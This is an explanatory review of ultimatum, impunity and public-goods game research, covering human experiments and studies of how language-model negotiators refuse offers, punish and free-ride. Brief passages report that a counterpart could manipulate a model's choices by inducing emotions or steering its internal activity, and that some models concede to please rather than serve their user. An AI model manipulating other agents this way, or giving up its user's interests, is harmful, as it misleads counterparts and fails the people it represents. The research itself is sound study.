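Fairness and anger may not be necessary to explain ultimatum play. In 1995, John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, and separately Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, proposed that players learn from their earnings. A responder who refuses 20 cents loses 20 cents, while the proposer loses $3.80. Because proposers lose much more from a refusal, they learn to stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them.

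Learning could also produce the impunity result. A proposer who takes the larger share under impunity never loses anything by it, and so never learns to do otherwise. Bolton and Zwick's conditions cannot separate learning from a wish to punish, because under either explanation we would expect more unequal offers once the veto is removed.

Abbink and colleagues describe a better test, which two of them ran in 1996 with Gary Bolton and Fang-Fang Tang. A refusal either punished or rewarded the proposer, and only the responder knew which. The responder's payoffs were the same in both cases, so someone who learned only from their own earnings would refuse equally often in each. But responders refused significantly more often when refusing would punish the proposer. Simulated learners matched the human refusal rate when a refusal was a punishment, but refused more often than people did when it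 was a reward.

In the 1999 experiment, responders refused 40.6% of the 8–2 offers when the proposer would see the refusal and 22.5% when the proposer would not (p = 0.051). The payoffs were the same in both cases, so a model based only on final payoffs, such as Fehr and Schmidt's, cannot explain the difference. Abbink and colleagues think that some responders were trying to teach proposers to make fairer offers. Nobody met the same partner twice, so any benefit would go to other responders. In the sessions with feedback, the refusal rate fell from 39.8% in the first four rounds to 29.1% in the last four, as fewer rounds remained in which a lesson could affect offers.

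Refusals taught proposers to make fairer offers, at least for a while. Proposers who had just had an 8–2 offer refused switched to an equal split 44% of the time, compared with 11% of those whose offer had been accepted. But after 46% of equal offers, the proposer went back to 8–2 in the next round. Responders seemed to earn the least in sessions with intermediate refusal rates, where they gave up money by refusing but didn't change proposers' behaviour much. This last pattern is tentative because there were only 12 sessions.

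Some of the departure from perfect equilibrium in the 1995 ultimatum cell could have come from people who had not worked out, or not yet learned, how to earn the most. In *Ultimatum Game Behavior in a Social-Preferences Vacuum Chamber*, Benndorf, Große Brinkhaus and von Siemens (2021) had people knowingly play against computers that copied the choices of human players from an earlier wave of the experiment. The participants had nobody to treat fairly or punish, but their play remained far from what the theory predicts for selfish players through the end of the experiment.

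### Weaker vetoes

Experimenters have tried several kinds of partial power between a full veto and none. Klempt and Pull (2009), in *Generosity, Greed and Gambling*, compared the ultimatum and dictator games with a "Yes-No game", in which the responder can veto the deal but must decide without seeing the offer. The amount to divide was either €8 or €20. In the version described here, the proposer knew the amount, but the responder knew only the odds.

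| Game | Average offer from €8 | Average offer from €20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 43% | 33% |
| Yes-No | 25% | 20% |
| Dictator | 27% | 22% |

Responders in the Yes-No game could destroy the proposer's earnings, as in the ultimatum game, but the offers they received did not differ significantly from those in the dictator game. A greedy offer was no more likely to provoke a refusal than a fair one, and no responder refused. To influence the offer, a responder must be able to refuse a bad one and accept a good one.

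The ultimatum responders in this experiment saw the amount on offer but not the total, so an offer of €4 could have been half of €8 or a fifth of €20. Proposers took advantage of this by keeping a significantly larger share of the €20, which they did not do in the other two games. Part of the veto's effect was therefore to make offers look fair.

A veto can also destroy only part of the money. In a version that Ramzi Suleiman introduced in 1996, a refusal multiplies both players' shares by a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is the ultimatum game, and at λ = 1 a refusal changes nothing. Applied to Bolton and Zwick's choices, a proposer who takes the unequal split earns x if the responder accepts and λx if not. If the responder refuses with probability p, the unequal split earns the same on average as a certain $2 when

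p = (1 − 2/x) / (1 − λ).

With a full veto, a third of responders must refuse the $3.00/$1.00 split to cancel the proposer's gain over an equal split. If a refusal destroys only half of each share, two-thirds must refuse. If it destroys less than a third of each share, the proposer gains even if every responder refuses. For the $3.80/$0.20 split, the same is true when a refusal destroys less than about 47% of each share. A weaker veto may therefore fail to deter the most unequal splits while still deterring milder ones.

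The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts that responders would be just as willing to use a weaker veto of this kind. A refusal shrinks the responder's money and the gap between the players by the same proportion, so the α needed to refuse each split is the same as in the ultimatum game, although the proposer loses less from each refusal.

How often people use a full veto also varies from place to place. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that some populations, such as the Gusii, almost universally refuse very unfair offers, while others, such as the Shuar, almost always accept them. A proposer who knows that responders will accept anything is about as free to make unfair offers as one under impunity.

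### The size of the effect

In Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's experiment, removing the veto lowered the average offer by about one cent out of ten. If the perfect-equilibrium offer is the smallest positive amount, that closed 26% of the gap between the average ultimatum offer and the equilibrium. The corresponding figures in Klempt and Pull's experiment were 54% when dictators divided €8 and 41% when they divided €20. These percentages are not directly comparable with Bolton and Zwick's, because they are based on average offers, whereas Bolton and Zwick counted games.

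Proposers' offers depend more on their own values when responders cannot veto them. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara found that proposers' moral views, measured by questionnaire, were more closely related to offers in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game. In a second study, moral appeals also affected offers more in the impunity game.

Bolton and Zwick were right that proposers offer less when responders cannot punish them. But their figure of 100% comes from ten people who had two options. These proposers could be sure of their money only if they took the larger share, and doing so still left responders a quarter of the total.

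## Does a veto protect an AI negotiator?

An agent that can refuse a deal never has to accept terms worse than no deal. In the ultimatum game a veto does more than that, because proposers who fear a refusal offer much more than the minimum. For an AI negotiator to get better offers in this way, three conditions have to hold:

- The agent has the power to refuse.
- The agent would refuse a poor offer, even one that is slightly better than no deal.
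- The proposer expects it to.

An agent trained to accept any gain has a veto but won't use it against a lopsided offer that still leaves it better off. Suppose a buyer's agent can get a machine part elsewhere for $100, and a supplier can make the part for $60. The veto only keeps the supplier's agent from charging more than $100. If the supplier's agent knows that the buyer's agent will accept any saving, it can charge $99 and keep $39 of the $40 that the deal creates.

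Whether an agent should hold out for more depends on how many proposers will see the refusal coming. Say it deals once with each of many proposers, who have $10 to divide and offer $1 when they expect no resistance. An agent that accepts every offer earns $1 each time. An agent that insists on $4 earns $4 from each proposer who knows about its minimum and nothing from the others, so insisting pays if more than a quarter of them know. More generally, if proposers offer s when they expect no resistance, and a share k of them will meet a known minimum of m, the minimum pays when

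k > s/m.

An instruction to maximise payoff is therefore ambiguous. An agent that applies it to each offer separately will take the $1, but one that applies it to its general policy may refuse, because a reputation for refusing is worth more than the dollar.

### Will language models refuse a poor offer?

Language models often refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. Albayaydh and Zhao summarise several studies in which models did so unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. They also suggest that training on human ratings can make a model agreeable, which may lead it to concede early whether or not that serves its user.

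A few words of instruction can make an AI negotiator much more likely to refuse an offer. In an early experiment, *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had two copies of GPT-4 divide $100 in each of five rounds. Guo told every player to pretend to be a human who maximises payoff and thinks strategically, and added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness" to the list. Against selfish proposers, the fair responders refused 17.8% of offers and the selfish responders 5%. When a selfish proposer had just lowered its offer, the fair responders refused 36.6% of the time and the selfish responders 7.7%.

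The fair responders received higher offers, averaging $30.94 compared with $28.55 for the other group, but they also gave up more money by refusing. Assuming the refused offers were about the same size in both groups, the fair responders earned more only if those offers averaged less than about $19. Proposers also tested their partners. Selfish proposers cut their offer by $3 to $4 after an acceptance and raised it by $5 to $6 after a refusal, so a responder that never refused would have received smaller and smaller offers.

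*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) tested Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, with pools of 2 to 10 units and whole-number offers. The model accepted any positive offer as a responder and offered between 46% and 48% of the pool as a proposer. Two copies of it would therefore split the money almost equally, even though the responder's veto poses no threat. The responder would lose its near-equal share if it met a proposer that had worked out that it accepts any positive offer.

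Corazzini and colleagues also estimate the model's α, its aversion to being behind, at about 0.45, below the 0.6 to 1.0 typical of people. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the acceptances, because a responder with an α above 0.125 in the Fehr–Schmidt model would refuse $1 out of $10. The acceptances are therefore a better guide to how the AI responds to low offers.

Reasoning before answering could weaken a model's threat further. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models that reason first come closer to maximising expected value. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, took a gamble almost exactly when its average payoff beat the sure amount. In a single ultimatum offer, the same rule means accepting anything above zero. Yet the model refused unfair offers more often when the experimenters induced sadness or disgust, through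 the prompt or by altering its internal activity. Tak and colleagues warn that people could use such methods to manipulate a model's choices. A counterpart able to change an agent's mood could presumably also make it less willing to refuse.

In repeated games, a payoff-maximiser has a reason to resist exploitation, and newer reasoning models do resist it. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 against partners that played either a generous or an extortionate strategy. The models' mean cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. These results are encouraging for agents that deal with the same supplier every month, but they are weak evidence about one-off purchases.

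A builder who makes a model more selfish to get a tougher negotiator could end up with one that accepts worse offers. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B when it played a generous dictator and a selfish one. The difference was used to construct a "steering vector", an adjustment added to the model's activity while it generates an answer. In this model, steering towards selfishness lowered offers in the ultimatum game, but it also weakened the veto by lowering the smallest offer the model would accept. Steering towards generosity raised both. The same adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so it wasn't simply pushing all numbers up or down.

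The language of the negotiation also affects how often AI responders refuse offers. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran ultimatum negotiations between four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Responders accepted 93% of the time in English, 87% in Punjabi and 84% in Gujarati. First offers were lower in Punjabi than in English, about 38 out of 100 instead of 43, which may explain the extra refusals. First offers in Gujarati were the same as in English, so responders seem to have been less willing to accept similar offers in that language. A company that tests its agent's willingness to refuse only in English could easily misjudge how the agent will behave in its other markets.

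### A test of refusal without punishment

In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) used Bolton and Zwick's impunity rules in an early test of how language models respond to unfair offers. They wanted realistic stories instead of abstract games, so they collected scenarios from paid writers and a language model. In each story, one party offers to share something with another, and the model being tested had to say whether the receiver should accept or reject a stingy offer.

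Chan and colleagues had intended to use the ultimatum game, but used the impunity rules instead because they found it "extremely difficult" to come up with convincing reasons why the proposer's share would also disappear if the responder declined. Everyday sharing tends to follow the impunity rules. If Charles offers his friend Jeremy some of his savings and Jeremy declines, Charles still has his savings.

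Among versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger ones recommended rejecting stingy offers more often than smaller ones did. Versions without that training showed no such trend. Whether the story described a single encounter or an endless series made no significant difference, although rejecting a stingy offer makes much more sense in a series.

Chan and colleagues say they measured a sense of injured reputation. The test can show whether a model will advise giving up a gain over an insult, but not whether the model would punish or whether a veto would bring better offers. A high refusal rate may even hurt a user, since an agent that refuses under impunity loses money and gains no leverage.

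A more useful test would give a model the same offers in the ultimatum game and the impunity game. An agent that refused $2 out of $10 in the ultimatum game but accepted it in the impunity game would be using its veto only where refusing reduces the proposer's payoff. People do this only in part, since they still refuse unfair offers under impunity, though about half as often.

The poor quality of the stories is another reason for caution. The checkers threw out 71% of the machine-written sharing stories, often because the proposer had no authority to divide the item. When Chan and colleagues rechecked a sample, they still found a false-positive rate of 28%.

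### Do proposers expect a refusal?

A responder's willingness to refuse is of little use if the proposer ignores it. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, asked ten models to divide sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, with and without a responder who could refuse. They asked each model each version of the question 150 times.

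Only five of the ten models offered more when the responder could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1. The other five (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Sonnet 4.5) gave more when the recipient had no veto. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish the two games. The models may instead have given more because the recipient had no protection against a low offer.

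DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the selfish proposer in the theory. As a dictator, it nearly always gave nothing. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, though it often offered more, and in its written reasoning it considered how little it could offer without being refused. An agent facing such a proposer gets as much as the proposer predicts the agent will insist on.

Other models seem to give too much weight to the risk of refusal. Araujo and Uhlig (*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, 2026) had six models propose how to divide sums from $10 to $10,000. They varied whether the model was playing for itself or advising a person, and whether the responder was a person or another AI.

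| Model | Average offer | Change when advising a person | Change when the responder is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | −10 points | +7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | No clear change | −24 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −13 points | +27 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −72 points | No clear change |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | No clear change | +7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −5 points | +13 points |

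*(Changes are estimates that allow for the size of the stake, in percentage points.)*

Two of the models offered well over half on average. In a revised version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig report that these offers reflect the models' estimates of the risk of refusal, not excessive politeness from training, as they had suspected in the January version. If so, these models resemble the proposers in Greiner's impunity experiments, who also overestimated that risk. A responder who faces such a proposer gets a larger offer without threatening to refuse.

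Four of the six models offered more to a person than to another AI, so an AI negotiator may get a worse offer than its user would have got in person. Gemma did the opposite. Llama 3.3 70B's offers changed most with its role. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that it offered another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself, and about 20% when advising a person. An agent that once got a generous offer from a model therefore should not count on another when that model is working for someone else.

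Most of these models are small, and none is among the strongest current ones. But models still differ from one another even as they have improved. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was the best predictor of how cooperative it was. The value of a veto is hard to judge without knowing which model is on the other side.

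### Stopping a bad deal without getting a better one

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) followed vetoes from the first request to the final vote. Copies of one language model represented three groups, and Ali instructed each copy to get the best payoff for its own group. One copy chose a single plan to put to a vote. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

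In the first study, GPT-4.1 played the same games under majority rule, where two votes were enough, and under unanimity, where each representative had a veto. Each of the 12 games with conflicting interests offered eight plans, only one of which would leave all three groups better off. Ali ran every game in two versions. The proposer saw the other representatives' messages in one version and only which plans they had nominated in the other. That made 24 final offers under each rule.

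Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 made one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected the group that would have lost, but in the other 22 cases everyone got the fallback, even though the list always included a plan that would have helped all three groups. The other representatives never nominated that plan in their 24 counteroffers under unanimity, and the proposers put it to a vote only twice.

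The model may simply have had trouble finding the one good compromise among eight plans. Ali's later experiments made this easier. They used Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from Alibaba, and cut the list to four plans:

- the proposer's favourite, which harmed one of the other groups
- two compromises that benefited everyone
- the fallback

Before the proposer chose, the representative of the threatened group could publicly request a plan. In one game, the plans paid the following amounts.

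| Plan | Proposer's group | Threatened group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise that the threatened group requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Plan that the proposer chose | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The proposer tried to get the 77 points. The threatened group would have fallen from 42 points to 33, so its representative voted no, and all three groups received the fallback. The veto saved the threatened group nine points, but did not get it the 58 points it had asked for, or even the 47 points from the other compromise.

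The proposer's own group also did badly. A proposer that thought one step ahead would have seen that the 77-point plan was certain to fail, leaving its group with 41 points. The best plan that could pass was worth 57, so the group ended up with 16 points fewer than it could have had. The rejected plan had the highest total of the four, and the proposer's group could have given the threatened group ten points out of its gain and still come out well ahead, but the rules did not allow such transfers.

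This proposer had everyone's payoffs and the requirement of three yes votes. Ali suspected that proposers were failing to connect the two, and tested this in 60 new games. In each game, Ali gave two copies of the proposer the same payoffs, request and reminder about the three votes, but also told one copy how many groups would gain from each plan.

The groups reached an agreement that benefited everyone in 6 of the 60 games without these counts and in 31 with them, a rise of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). They reached one only with the counts in 26 games and only without them in one game. In 28 games, including the 41/42/42 game, they didn't reach one in either copy.

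Even 31 out of 60 is no better than chance, since two of the four plans benefited everyone and a random pick would have landed on one of them half the time. Without the counts, proposers did far worse, because the plan that paid them most always harmed someone. If they had always proposed what the threatened group's representative requested, every game would have had a vote on a mutually beneficial plan, because the representative asked for one all 60 times.

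The voters, by contrast, made no mistakes in the 120 votes. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the threatened group's representative vetoed all 83 that would have harmed the group. The setup helps explain this record. Ali had screened the model for its ability to reject losing offers when its vote was decisive, and each voter saw its payoffs from the offer and the fallback side by side. Outside such an experiment, an agent often has to estimate what a contract is worth and what it could get elsewhere.

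Refusing also required no sacrifice, unlike in the ultimatum game. The threatened group got 42 points by voting no and 33 by voting yes, so a purely selfish voter would have refused. Ali's results therefore show that a language model can reliably protect its group from a loss, but not that it would turn down a small gain to get a fairer share. If the proposer had been able to offer the threatened group 43 points, a representative that only compared the offer with the fallback would have voted yes.

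Giving each representative a veto made harmful deals fail, but better deals depended on the proposer. The easiest way to improve deals in these experiments was to give the proposer a column of numbers showing which plans everyone had reason to support. One model played all three roles, with known payoffs and a single final offer, so this result may not carry over to negotiations between different models or with private information.

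### How people treat AI negotiators

When the counterparty is a person, how well a veto protects an agent also depends on what people think of machines that refuse. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US to rate the social appropriateness of choices made by language models acting for someone else. Participants earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen question matched the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believe others approve of.

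Participants did not object when a machine refused a human's offer, although the researchers had expected them to because people tend to see machines as tools that should accept what they are given. The participants' ratings of refusals by a language model did not differ significantly from their ratings of refusals by a person (p = 0.17). A company whose agent turns down unfair offers is thus unlikely to cause outrage merely because the agent is a machine.

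People judged offers from machines more strictly. In the dictator game, they rated an equal split most appropriate for both a person and a language model, but rated eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when a model made them. In the ultimatum game, they thought it more acceptable overall to refuse an offer from a model than the same offer from a person. Oddly, this difference was significant only for offers of 6 or more out of 10, where the responder has no unfairness to punish.

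People may approve of a refusal without expecting one, and proposers' offers depend on what they expect. The evidence on whether people treat machines worse is mixed. In a large online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), people were less fair, trusting and cooperative towards their partners when ChatGPT made those partners' decisions for them. Ozkes and Hanaki (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, both when making offers and when answering them. Their participants were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person, which suggests that an agent may benefit from saying whom it represents. But the decisions in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment also affected other people, and fairness still declined.

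Dvorak and colleagues found no such decline when people were unsure whether they were dealing with a person or a language model. A user can therefore gain at the other side's expense by keeping an agent's identity vague. The participants seem to have understood this, because they often delegated their decisions to ChatGPT, especially when the other player would not be told.

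## Do language-model agents punish usefully when given the means?

Costly punishment is still possible after a counterpart has taken more than its share, when it is too late for a veto. The power to punish can keep a group of people cooperating, but it mostly hasn't done so among language models. In the most direct comparison, small models contributed slightly less to a common pool once they could punish each other. The clearest benefit appeared in groups of different models where one agent acted as manager and could reward the others as well as punish them.

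### How punishment supports cooperation

Researchers usually study costly punishment with the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 tokens, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44 and leaves them with 24 each. A player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

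In the version with punishment, the players see what everyone contributed and can then spend tokens to punish each other. Each token spent takes three from the target. A free-rider gains 12 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20, so the others can cancel the gain by spending four tokens. If the three contributors split this equally, each spends only 1⅓ tokens.

But each of them would rather let the other two pay. Players who care only about money would never punish in the last round, because there is no later round for it to improve. They would not punish or contribute in earlier rounds either, by the same backward reasoning as in the ultimatum game. The power to punish therefore leaves the perfect equilibrium unchanged, and any effect it has must come from players who are willing to punish at a loss or who expect others to be.

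Many people are willing to punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) takes its human baseline from experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) and by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008). Without punishment, people first contributed about half of their tokens, then gave less over time. In the final round they contributed 3.0 tokens on average, compared with 15.2 when they could punish.

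Some people also punish the most generous players, and Herrmann and his co-authors found that this is more common in some societies than in others. One explanation is that free-riders are taking revenge on the contributors who punished them. Whatever the motive, such punishment makes contributing less attractive.

### Does adding punishment raise contributions?

Teo ran the game with and without punishment using Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Four copies of the same model played ten rounds together.

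| Players | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

*(Contributions out of 20 tokens. B stands for billion parameters.)*

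The models had less free-riding to correct than people did. Even without punishment, the 7B model contributed slightly more than people do when they can be punished. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the 32B model kept 12 of its 20 tokens and still didn't contribute more when its partners could punish it.

Another possible reason is that these models hardly adapt during a game. People's contributions fall from round to round, while the models' contributions usually stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that each model settles on a level it associates with this type of game and doesn't revise it during play. Punishment works by changing what the target does next, so it can have little effect on such a player. The 32B model was able to respond to others, since it matched their contributions when the prompt stated what they would give, but it rarely did so in actual play.

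The figures in the table come from prompts that called the sanction a "deduction". Teo also tried "fee", "points" and "punishment" with four of the models. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and label, final contributions were lower than without a punishment stage. The size of the drop was much less consistent. For the 14B model, it was 1.8 tokens with "punishment" and 6.6 with "points".

Punishment may work better when one agent is in charge of it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models from six companies in groups of five. One agent in each group was the manager and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token changed the target's payoff by three.

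Without a manager, agents running on xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases, and those running on Alibaba's Qwen Plus never contributed. With a manager, the rates were 100% for Grok and between 56% and 76% for Qwen. These figures exaggerate the manager's effect, because the managed agents could also send messages. In a separate test, messages alone raised the rate to 95% for Grok and 62% for Qwen. All of these rates count even a one-token contribution as cooperation.

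Seyedin and colleagues made a fairer comparison with groups of different models, which could talk whether or not they had a manager. Each group left out one of the six models. With an elected manager, every group cooperated 99–100% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five groups with Qwen and by half a point in the group without it. In the unmanaged groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models drifted towards contributing nothing by the end of the 20 rounds.

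A manager therefore seems to help when a group includes a habitual free-rider. It may not be necessary if the other members are cooperative enough, since four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one of Qwen had a cooperation rate of 99.5% without a manager. Managers could reward as well as punish, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of punishment. However, Grok used only punishment as manager, and the groups it managed earned nearly as much as those Claude managed. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only five times, and none of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

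A manager also differs from a negotiator because it supervises a group that can vote it out, whereas a buyer's agent that fines a supplier is judging its own dispute.

### Whom do models punish?

Three of the small models punished the wrong players, those who contributed more. In Teo's experiment, each extra token that an agent contributed increased the punishment it received by 0.62 for the 1.5B model, 0.54 for the 7B model and 0.41 for the 14B model. An agent in one of those groups could reduce its punishment by contributing less. The 32B model punished low contributors more, and the other two models showed almost no pattern.

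Revenge doesn't explain why the agents punished generous contributors. They did not know who had punished them, and the punishment an agent received in one round barely correlated with the punishment it gave in the next. The 1.5B and 14B models also singled out generous contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Teo suggests that these models target whoever stands out most.

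These results are tentative because the pattern changed considerably with the wording of the prompt. The software also recorded zero punishment whenever it could not interpret a model's reply, so the models may have tried to punish more than was recorded. Targeting punishment well was not enough to make it useful, since the 32B model's contributions also fell slightly.

Larger models are often willing to punish when the prompt makes clear who did wrong. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave models two situations, 100 times each. In the first, the model had given 50 points to a partner, who received 100 and gave nothing back. In the second, the model watched one player take 30 points from another, who lost 50. In both, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from the offender.

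| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Punished a partner who gave nothing back | Punished a player who took from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |

GPT-4o almost always punished on behalf of a stranger but seldom on its own behalf. A company that wanted a tough negotiator would presumably want the opposite. However, the player who wronged the stranger had taken points, while GPT-4o's own partner had only failed to return a favour. That difference may have influenced GPT-4o's choices more than who the victim was.

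Models with reasoning, which work through a problem at length before answering, punished their own partners less often in all three of these families and in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the victim was someone else, reasoning reduced punishment in the OpenAI and Google models but increased it in DeepSeek's and Anthropic's. Li and Shirado conclude that the effect of reasoning on punishment depends on the model and the situation.

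The prompts described a single encounter and left future dealings uncertain. A model that punished gave up 6 points and could not see whether its partner behaved better afterwards. The results therefore measure willingness to punish, and a high rate of punishment is not evidence that it would do any good.

### Rewards, punishments and what they cost

When language models can choose between rewarding and punishing, they mostly reward. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could sanction each other and a group without sanctions. It then received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its group's pool. Contributions grew by 60%, and the group's members split the total equally.

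Agents received 20 more tokens. In the group with sanctions, they could spend one to give another member one token or take three away.

For comparison, people in a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach gradually moved to the group with sanctions.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
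|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (by the end) | – | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
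| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama matched people's contributions with very little punishment, and GPT-4o used essentially none. Agents showed a similar preference in *Internal vs. External* (2026), where they discussed rules for their group in 30 trials. They often proposed that the system or an overseer apply penalties, but never that agents pay to punish each other.

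The preference for rewards has a practical advantage. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. If nobody contributes or punishes, everyone in this game ends a round with 40 tokens, and each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. Average earnings per agent are therefore

40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (average number of punishment tokens spent).

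By this formula, Llama's agents should have earned 51.2 tokens a round given their contributions. They earned 46.8, so they lost about 4.4 to punishment. GPT-4o's agents contributed five tokens fewer than Llama's and still earned more, because they lost almost nothing to punishment. Agents using the high-reasoning version of o3-mini lost more than ten tokens a round. They would have earned more if they had all contributed nothing and punished no one, although this result comes from a single run.

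Punishment probably wasn't what kept Llama's contributions up, so they probably don't justify the losses. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues weakened punishment so that each token spent removed only one from the target, Llama contributed 18.8 tokens instead of 18.7. This was also a single run, but it is consistent with Llama contributing anyway.

Agents can contribute more and still earn less. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play ten rounds of the standard four-player game with punishment. When the models could signal their intentions beforehand, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of their tokens, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Agents that announced they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

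Under the payoff rules, agents making those contributions would have earned about 258 tokens without communication and 285 with it if nobody had punished. Punishment therefore reduced the average agent's earnings by about 73 tokens without communication and 158 with it. Both groups ended up below the 200 tokens that each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to train agents for this game on simpler ones. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a lesson that went into the agents' next prompt. The full course began with short prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by betraying the others, but all do better if nobody does. Agents that took this course earned 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4% less than untrained agents, who earned 211.7.

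The lessons themselves seem to have caused the damage. Agents that played the same sequence but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1. Agents given real lessons treated betrayal as inevitable in 62% of the reasoning that Madmoun and Lahlou examined, compared with under 5% for those given bland advice. Lessons could also make agents too quick to punish. After a shorter course, one agent punished a player for contributing 10 tokens when the others had given 12 to 15, citing its earlier lessons.

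Small differences in these results may not mean much, because untrained agents that could not communicate earned 211.7 tokens in one part of the study and 184.4 in another, under what appear to be the same rules. The losses from communication and from the full course are larger than that gap.

### Why reasoning models free-ride

OpenAI's o1-mini avoided the group with sanctions 72% of the time and usually contributed little or nothing. Its written reasoning was that a group without sanctions cannot enforce cooperation, so it could earn the most by contributing zero, which is correct for a single round.

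Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not give the agents a goal, so o1-mini's aim of maximising its own payoff came from its interpretation of the task. Among models that drifted into free-riding, 28% of the explanations for their contributions mentioned exploiting what others contributed, compared with 0.1% among cooperative models. Such explanations do not always reveal what caused a decision.

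Experiments that change how much a single model reasons give better evidence that reasoning itself matters. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time in a one-round public goods game when asked to decide immediately, but 33% of the time when made to work through 15 steps first.

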